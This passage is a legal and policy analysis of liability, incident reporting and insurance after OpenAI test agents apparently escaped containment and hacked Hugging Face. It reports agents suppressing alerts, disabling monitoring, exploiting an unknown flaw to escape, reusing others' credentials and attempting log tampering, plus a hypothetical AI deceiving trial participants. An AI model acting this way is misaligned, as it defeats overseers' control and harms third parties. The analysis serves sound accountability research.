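The court orders that the state wants could matter much more than the money. For example, a judge could require OpenAI to monitor its tests properly and punish the company for disobeying. OpenAI reported in October that it had discovered that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and Boone notes that the complaint cites this discovery. If agents can still do this, there is a good case for an order even without another attack. But the judge would have to write safety rules for an AI laboratory with very little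 guidance from the legislature.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seems to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

The complaint about unequal treatment has some merit. Four days earlier, four nonprofit groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the same California law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs such as these groups can use this law only if they have lost money or property.

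But OpenAI's reply is a weak defence. The 1932 tugboat case established that a whole industry can be careless. And if every laboratory had already identified the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

### Would a negligence claim by Hugging Face succeed?

The attack on Hugging Face closely resembles a case imagined by Van der Merwe and colleagues, in which a worm escapes from an AI company's test. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, was careless, and caused it a loss.

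Duty should be the easy part to establish, as it is in the worm case. No criminal was involved, so the disagreement over whether a developer must guard against criminals who misuse its model does not arise. OpenAI also could not blame the agents, because AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, bars a developer from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 still lets a developer argue that the harm was unforeseeable, but that would be hard here because the law requires a company to foresee only the general kind of harm, not the exact route of an accident. OpenAI had told these models to break into computers, removed some of their safeguards, and seen agents take control of software in its own network. In May, agents in other tests had used Hugging Face users' published credentials, though OpenAI's report doesn't say when the company learned of this.

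Whether OpenAI was careless is more open to dispute. After 5 July it took the damaged software offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. The agents then used a different, previously unknown flaw. OpenAI could reasonably say that no company can repair a flaw before anyone discovers it. But the test was designed to see whether the models could find new flaws, so it was risky to rely on one piece of software both to supply the agents and to keep them off the internet. OpenAI accepts in its report that safety controls need to be independent of one another, as the example of the shared pressure sensor shows.

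OpenAI's report also concludes that the safeguards it uses for its commercial products would have detected the attack as unsafe. OpenAI had good reason not to let those safeguards block the agents, because that would have spoiled the measurement. But it could have used them to monitor the agents and alert staff without affecting the measurement.

The Learned Hand test makes this omission look serious. Suppose the extra monitoring would have cost $200,000, and the chance of a harmful escape was 1 in 50. If monitoring would have prevented the escape, OpenAI owed the precaution as long as the expected harm was more than:

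$200,000 ÷ 0.02 = $10 million

Hugging Face may have lost less than that, but a court would consider the harm a careful company should have expected, not just the harm that happened. Agents loose on the internet could have attacked a hospital.

The weakest part of the claim may be the loss. Hugging Face had to investigate, repair its systems and replace credentials, and it could argue that the agents damaged its property by altering those systems. Companies that only lost business because a platform was unavailable would have a harder time. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover lost income after a huge gas leak drove away their customers. A jury could also reduce Hugging Face's damages because of flaws in its own security. If liability did not depend on fault, claimants would not have to prove carelessness, but they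 would still have to show that the law covers their losses.

Hugging Face may have little desire to sue. OpenAI gave it access to models for cyber defence, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for working with the company. That is a sensible response for one company, but it leaves the state to deal with the wider risk.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the inquiry began in the summer and the agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*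 (2026).

The FTC is using its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. That power is better suited to a company's false safety promises to its customers than to an attack on a third party, because an unfair practice must cause substantial injury to consumers. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this general ban. It can obtain an order requiring changes, and seek penalties if the company breaks the order.

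### Does the EU exempt research?

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. But some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

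Article 2(8) of the Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. OpenAI never intended to sell the prototype, so the exemption seems to fit it well. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which would be hard to apply to an escape.

The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI sells that model, and the exemption covers it only before its release in Europe. Article 55 requires developers to address systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale or use. The reference to development would mean little if a developer could ignore dangers inside its own laboratory. On this reading, the Commission could examine how OpenAI contained and monitored GPT-5.6 Sol, even though another model did most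 of the damage.

OpenAI could also argue against a fine because the attack took place in July, just before the Commission gained the power to fine such developers.

A research exemption makes sense for experiments whose failures stay in the laboratory, but much less for experiments that can reach other people's computers. The EU could keep the exemption for contained tests and end it when a model gets out of the test environment.

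### Five reporting deadlines

Several laws and bills would require someone to tell the authorities about an incident like this one, but they start counting at different moments.

| Rule | Who must report | When the clock starts | Time allowed | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU) | Operators of important services, including cloud companies | When the operator becomes aware of a significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller report | In force through national laws |
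| CIRCIA (U.S.) | Covered companies in the 16 critical sectors | When the company reasonably believes a serious cyber incident has occurred | 72 hours | CISA's rule still forthcoming in June |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers | When the developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force |
| AI Act, systemic-risk models | The developer | When the developer learns of a serious incident | Without undue delay; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach under the code of practice | In force |
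| AI Kill Switch Act (U.S.) | Developers covered by the bill | When the developer learns of a covered incident | 15 days | Not law; introduced on 23 July |

The first reporting deadline would have been Hugging Face's. NIS2 covers cloud services, and Hugging Face rents out computing power as well as hosting files, so it may qualify. The theft of private code could make the incident significant enough to require a report. If the company noticed the intrusion on Monday 13 July, its warning would have been due on Tuesday and its fuller report on Thursday, the day it told the public. France's failure to meet the EU's deadline for putting NIS2 into national law complicates this, since Hugging Face has an office there.

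CIRCIA, the 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents, would also have given Hugging Face until that Thursday to report, if its rule had been in force and covered the company. Either report would have described a break-in by an unknown attacker. Officials could have warned other platforms but could not have told OpenAI to stop its tests.

Most of OpenAI's reporting deadlines would have run from 20 July, when it found its connection to the attack. The code of practice would have required a report by 25 July, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Kill Switch Act would have required one by 4 August, if it had been law and its exclusion for structured testing did not apply. *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, presents the attack as a reason for the bill, so the exclusion needs rewriting if it might exempt the attack.

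SB 53 may not have applied. It covers a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to produce it. The attempts to tamper with logs might meet that definition, in which case the deadline was also 4 August. The AI Act's separate two-day deadline for disrupting critical infrastructure would not have applied, because it is part of the rules for high-risk systems, which were not yet in force.

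OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack on 21 July, before any of the deadlines counted from 20 July had passed, so shorter deadlines would have made little difference. The delay came from the week in which OpenAI did not know what its agents had done. Deadlines counted from discovery exclude that time, so they give a company with poor monitoring longer to report than one with good monitoring. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by counting from when a careful developer should have discovered the incident.

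### What infrastructure rules would have changed

Making AI a critical infrastructure sector would not have stopped the attack, because designation creates few duties. But doing so, or adding OpenAI to the existing information technology sector, might have brought the company under CIRCIA, the federal incident-reporting law. If CIRCIA had covered OpenAI and the law's reporting rule had been in force, the discovery of 5 July could have triggered a duty to report within 72 hours. The report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

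Even that is uncertain. CIRCIA excludes break-ins done in good faith at the owner's request, such as security tests. OpenAI had asked its agents to hack, though not that software. And CISA, with many of its posts empty, might not have read the report and acted on it within three days.

Rules on fail-safes would have helped more. OpenAI could have stopped this test in June with little harm to anyone else, whereas stopping a hospital's AI can hurt patients. OpenAI eventually stopped work on the prototype on 25 July. A simple rule would require a test to halt automatically when agents get past a barrier, and to restart only after someone outside the testing team has approved the repairs. On 27 June, the decision belonged to on-call staff, who may not have had the authority or information to stop an important experiment.

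One American rule for chemical plants is a useful model. It gives plants that handle very dangerous chemicals 48 hours to start investigating any incident that caused a catastrophic release or could reasonably have caused one. The rule covers near misses because the next leak may reach a nearby town. OpenAI investigated promptly on 5 July, but it did not have to show its findings to anyone who might have recognised the danger. It restarted the tests on 7 July, the day its report would have been due if developers had to report every containment failure to the government within 48 hours.

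## Strict liability and compulsory insurance: nuclear power as a model

If Hugging Face could sue OpenAI over the July attack under strict liability, OpenAI could not avoid liability by showing that it had taken reasonable care. American courts apply this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. For nuclear power, Congress added compulsory insurance and a limit on what the industry has to pay. Some lawyers and researchers want similar rules for advanced AI, though far fewer companies would share the cost of a disaster than in nuclear power.

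### Where negligence falls short

Reasonable care can leave a serious risk in place. In the 2024 essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil describes a developer that runs all the standard tests before releasing a model. If a criminal then gets round the safeguards and uses the model for a huge scam, the developer is unlikely to be liable, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards probably wouldn't hold. Courts also tend to ask narrow questions. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Similarly, a court might examine how a developer tested a model without asking whether the developer should have built it.

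Carelessness is also hard to prove when the technology is new. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) notes that judges and juries might have to make sense of cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care required. Strict liability would spare them that work, but it would not help a victim who cannot show that AI caused the harm, such as someone who never learns how a thief obtained her password.

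### A company can lose only what it owns

Neither kind of liability can make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion and its model carries a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion loss:

Expected harm: 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion

Expected liability: 1% × $50 billion = $0.5 billion

The developer bears only a twentieth of the risk it creates. A $1 billion safeguard that removed the danger would save the public $10 billion on average, but buying it would leave the developer $500 million worse off. A safeguard that reduced the damage from $1 trillion to $100 billion would be worth nothing to the developer, because either amount would bankrupt it.

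Even $50 billion may be too optimistic, because much of an AI company's value depends on future profits that investors might no longer expect after a catastrophe.

Compulsory insurance can reduce this problem by making developers pay each year for a remote risk. If the law required $100 billion of cover and an insurer thought there was a 1 percent chance each year of paying out the full amount, the annual premium would be at least $1 billion. A developer that halved the risk could save $500 million a year, provided the insurer could tell that the risk had fallen.

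### How the Price-Anderson Act works

In the 1950s, American electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could ruin them. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which it extended in 2024 to the end of 2065. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that the companies that own reactors must assume all liability for nuclear damage to the public. If a supplier's faulty valve causes an accident, the victims don't have to work out who made it. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.

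The money to pay them comes in layers:

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can provide for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Deferred premiums | Owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, up to $158 million per reactor | $15 billion |
| Surcharge of 5 percent | The same owners, up to $7.9 million per reactor | $750 million |
| Further compensation | Congress decides whether anyone pays | No set amount |

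The first three layers add up to about $16.3 billion, which is also the limit on the industry's liability. Owners pay for the site insurance every year, and the average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They pay the deferred premiums only after an accident that costs more than the site insurance covers. Owners don't have to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full $158 million per reactor would take more than six years, and some victims of a very large accident could wait a long time for their money.

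The federal government originally provided most of the cover. In 1957 private insurers could offer only $60 million, and the government promised another $500 million. As more reactors joined the pool, their owners' contributions replaced the government's, and by November 1982 the federal promise had effectively ended for large reactors. Congress still has to consider further help if damage exceeds the cap, but the act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

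The pool also gives every owner a financial reason to support strict inspections of other companies' plants, because it may have to pay $158 million for another owner's mistake. In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the industry set up an organisation whose experts inspect members' plants. Insurance was only one of the reasons for creating it, and federal inspectors have far stronger powers.

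### What the insurers have paid

Three Mile Island remains the most expensive American reactor accident for these insurers. They advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, compensated more than 600 people and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. The insurers paid about $71 million in total. A draft of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2021 report to Congress attributes $42 million of this to compensation and $29 million to expenses.

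The same draft puts total payments from 1957 to 2018 at about $522 million, for 243 alleged incidents. Most of the claims concerned policies that the Price-Anderson rules require. No accident has used up the first layer of insurance, so the owners have never had to pay the deferred premiums.

This is good evidence that the system can pay for a moderate accident quickly, but little evidence of how it would handle a very large one. In the commission's draft, estimates of the off-site economic costs of the worst accidents at American plants range from $6 billion to $57 billion. The Congressional Research Service reports that damage to the public from Japan's 2011 Fukushima disaster exceeded $90 billion. A similar American accident involving three reactors would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion, because the cap applies separately to each reactor.

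### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics object that the cap lets reactor owners avoid paying for the worst accidents. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2021), a budget watchdog, calls it a major subsidy. The American Nuclear Society, a professional association, says the act benefits the public at very little cost to taxpayers.

The liability cap saves a reactor's owner the difference between its current premium and the premium for unlimited cover. In 2008, when the cap was about $10 billion, the Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* estimated this subsidy at roughly $600,000 a year for each reactor, probably less than 1 percent of the cost of power from a new plant. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be only about 1 percent of that cost.

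The office warned that its estimate was not precise, and the published figures do not fit together. It describes an accident that does $500 billion of damage and happens three times in 100 million years:

$500 billion × 3 ÷ 100 million = $15,000 a year

That is a fortieth of the $600,000. The cap is a subsidy because somebody else bears the loss above it, though the subsidy may well be small. Its size is hard to estimate because it depends on the probability of accidents that have never happened in the United States. The same difficulty in estimating probability makes the Learned Hand test hard to apply to AI.

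### Treating AI like dynamite

Weil wants courts to treat the development of frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting or keeping a tiger. A developer would then pay for foreseeable harm from the inherent dangers of its work, however careful it had been. Weil argues that developers understand their models better than any regulator does, so having to pay for the damage would give them a reason to delay a model when even the best available safeguards were not good enough.

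Porcaro uses OpenAI's attack on other companies to make a similar case. Some risk to other people's computers seems to remain whatever precautions a developer takes, just as dynamite remains dangerous however carefully it is handled. Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the organisation using it could be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect full damages from either. This would help someone hurt by a small company that rented its AI from a large one. But a hospital could also have to pay for a fault in a model it had no means of inspecting. Delta is trying to escape that position in its lawsuit against CrowdStrike.

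Courts may not accept the comparison with dynamite. They usually reserve this kind of strict liability for uncommon activities, and more than a billion people use AI. Training a frontier model is uncommon, so the case for strict liability is stronger against developers than against users. Porcaro also concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of physical injury or property damage, not stolen data or financial loss. Damage caused by an AI system opening the wrong valves at a waterworks would fit the doctrine more easily than the theft of files from Hugging Face.

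A legislature could avoid these doubts by writing the rule into a statute. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute proposed holding developers strictly liable only for catastrophic harm caused by the most powerful systems (Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*). That is easier to justify than strict liability for every AI mistake, which would treat someone injured by an AI driver better than someone injured in the same way by a careful human driver. But catastrophes are also the cases in which companies are least able to pay damages.

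### Making companies pay for near misses

Weil proposes to address the problem of limited assets with punitive damages, which courts award to punish and deter rather than to compensate. When an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer would pay for the larger risk as well as the actual damage. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. A system with the same tendency to deceive might have done far more damage if it had waited for a better opportunity.

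The method works only if near misses are much more common than disasters. If there are 1,000 near misses for every $1 trillion catastrophe, an extra $1 billion in damages for each near miss would make developers bear the full expected cost. If there are only ten, each award would have to be $100 billion, twice what the company in the earlier example is worth. Weil accepts that if near misses turn out to be rare, other safeguards may be necessary, such as official approval before release.

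American constitutional law is a further obstacle, because the Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. Punitive damages for a near miss that caused $10 million of harm would therefore rarely exceed $90 million, far less than the $1 billion required. Punishing near misses would also give companies another reason to hide them. Even without this threat, OpenAI did not disclose most of the losses of control in its tests. Punitive damages would therefore need to come with compulsory reporting and outside access to companies' records.

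### Could AI developers share the cost?

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a closer copy of the nuclear system. Developers alone would be liable for the most serious AI accidents, regardless of fault and up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. Trout expects insurers to study how accidents could happen, monitor developers and lobby for stricter rules, as they have done in nuclear power.

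Kierans and colleagues see the cap as a possible reward for developers that document their safety work thoroughly. A federal body would certify these developers, and the prospect of limited liability would encourage companies to take part. However, the cap could weaken the incentive to prevent the largest disasters. If the $50 billion company above received a $10 billion cap, its expected liability would fall from $500 million to $100 million. Weil rejects a cap for AI because caps are designed to secure compensation, not to prevent catastrophes. Weil adds that engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody can write rules that would guarantee the safety of frontier AI.

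The size of the industry also limits what a pool could cover. Six developers could raise $15 billion by paying $2.5 billion each, which is about two weeks of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Covering a $1 trillion loss would take about $167 billion from each. A pool could pay for a disaster on the scale that Price-Anderson covers, but not for the catastrophes that worry Weil most.

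The pool might also run short of money when victims needed it. By May 2012, 14 months after the Fukushima disaster began, every Japanese reactor was offline. If governments suspended similar AI models after an accident, all the companies that owed deferred premiums could lose much of their income at once. An AI pool would be more reliable if developers paid in advance, although this would tie up money they could spend on safety or other things.

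### What insurers would need to know

Insurers cannot set a fair premium without an idea of how often accidents happen and what they cost. Car insurers can estimate both from millions of past accidents, but AI insurers have no record of a catastrophe. Nuclear insurers had the same problem in 1957 and still do, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft, so they rely on professional judgement instead of statistics. They also divide each risk among a group of companies, 23 of them in 2019.

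Given that experience, the lack of loss history for AI is a reason to start with modest cover rather than give up on insurance. But reactor designs change slowly, and nuclear insurers can use engineers' models of how pumps and valves might fail. An AI developer may replace its leading model several times a year, and nobody has an equally good way to analyze how one might go wrong. Insurance priced by guesswork would still help victims but do little to reward safer developers.

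For now, many insurers are moving away from covering AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Ordinary American policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but Price-Anderson provides other cover. A utility whose insurer excludes AI may have no other cover, and might learn this only after an accident. Even if legislators are not ready to create an insurance pool, they could require insurers to state clearly whether a policy covers AI.

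### Who should carry the insurance?

A reactor has one owner that controls how it runs, but AI in a hospital may involve a model developer, a cloud company, the business that adapted the model and the hospital itself. Making the developer liable for everything would be simple, but the hospital would have less reason to check the AI's advice or train its staff.

A better way to decide where strict liability should apply is to ask, as Logue (2026) does in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, what risk remains after everyone has taken precautions, who can reduce it and who can insure it. An AI financial adviser is a poor candidate for strict liability because a market fall can hit all its customers at once, and the company can neither prevent that nor insure against it. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, also favour different rules for different uses and harms.

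Under this approach, a developer would insure against its model escaping from the laboratory, since nobody else could prevent that. The water utility would be responsible for fitting an independent pressure switch, and the company that sold it an AI controller would be responsible for defects in the controller. Disputes would remain when several of them had made mistakes, but victims could be paid before the companies divided the bill.

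Open models are much harder to fit into such a system than reactors, whose locations regulators know. A law could require a developer to buy insurance before publishing a model's weights, but the insurer could not monitor or withdraw the copies. Weil thinks a developer might plausibly be liable when someone uses its open model to do harm, even if the model has been modified somewhat. But collecting damages could be impossible if the developer is abroad and has no assets in the victim's country.

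The history of nuclear power supports Ramakrishnan's view that lawsuits alone are not enough. Since Price-Anderson was passed, Congress has relied on licences and inspections as well as insurance to keep reactors safe.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union abandoned a separate directive on AI liability in early 2025, but its revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, addresses much of the same liability. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. Manufacturers are liable for harm caused by defective products even if they were careful.

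The family in the earlier example, who fell ill from water supplied by a plant with a faulty AI controller, would therefore have a claim. They would have to show that the controller was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused their illness. The new rules make this easier by allowing a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and to presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that the defect or link is likely.

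The directive covers only some of the losses from such a failure:

| Loss caused by the faulty controller | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A resident falls ill | Yes, including for medically recognised psychological harm |
| A burst main ruins a family's furniture | Yes |
| Flooding destroys personal files on a home computer | Yes |
| A café closes for a week and loses its income | No, because this is purely economic loss |
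| The flood ruins the café's ovens | No, because the café uses them only for business |
| The utility has to replace its pumps | No, because companies cannot claim for their own losses |

The directive would therefore not have helped Delta after the CrowdStrike outage. National law may still allow such claims, but often only with proof of fault or under a contract that limits them. Most of the damage from a large infrastructure failure can fall into these categories.

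Manufacturers can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although EU countries may restrict this defence. This defence could matter for AI because developers do not fully understand how their models work. A company that never put a model on the market also has a defence, so the directive is poorly suited to harm caused by an unreleased prototype that escapes. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product is liable for the product.

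The directive sets no cap on liability and does not require manufacturers to carry insurance. If the company responsible is insolvent, EU countries may compensate victims through existing or new national schemes, but they don't have to. A small software supplier could therefore owe full compensation to every injured resident but be able to pay very few of them.

### Liability proposals in Congress

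After the attack on Hugging Face, a Senate subcommittee took up the same questions at a hearing on 30 September. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, summed up the proposed rule as "if you break it, you pay for it." Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that existing laws may already offer some ways to hold companies responsible (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group asked for an order against further intrusions, not damages, and OpenAI called the case meritless.

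Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want both developers and operators of AI agents to be liable for hacking, with civil and criminal penalties. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that they had introduced a bill, but Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described it that day as upcoming. Roll Call also noted that Hawley's position conflicts with that of much of the Republican party and the White House.

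Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that Hawley wants AI developers to face product-liability standards. Those standards would not always produce the simple rule he described. When a victim challenges a product's design, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which reopens much of the argument about whether the developer was careless. If Congress wants developers to pay regardless of fault, it will have to write that into the law.

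In the House, Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act on 7 October. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. This matters for infrastructure because patients and residents injured by a failure usually have no contract with the developer. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* described the proposal as draft legislation. *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026) reports that Cantwell's framework, published the same day, also included developer accountability among its six principles.

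Any of these proposals that have not become law when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Hawley's support may help a liability bill attract some Republican votes. A new law could give more victims the right to sue, but unless it also requires insurance or another source of money, victims of the largest disasters may win cases against companies that cannot pay.
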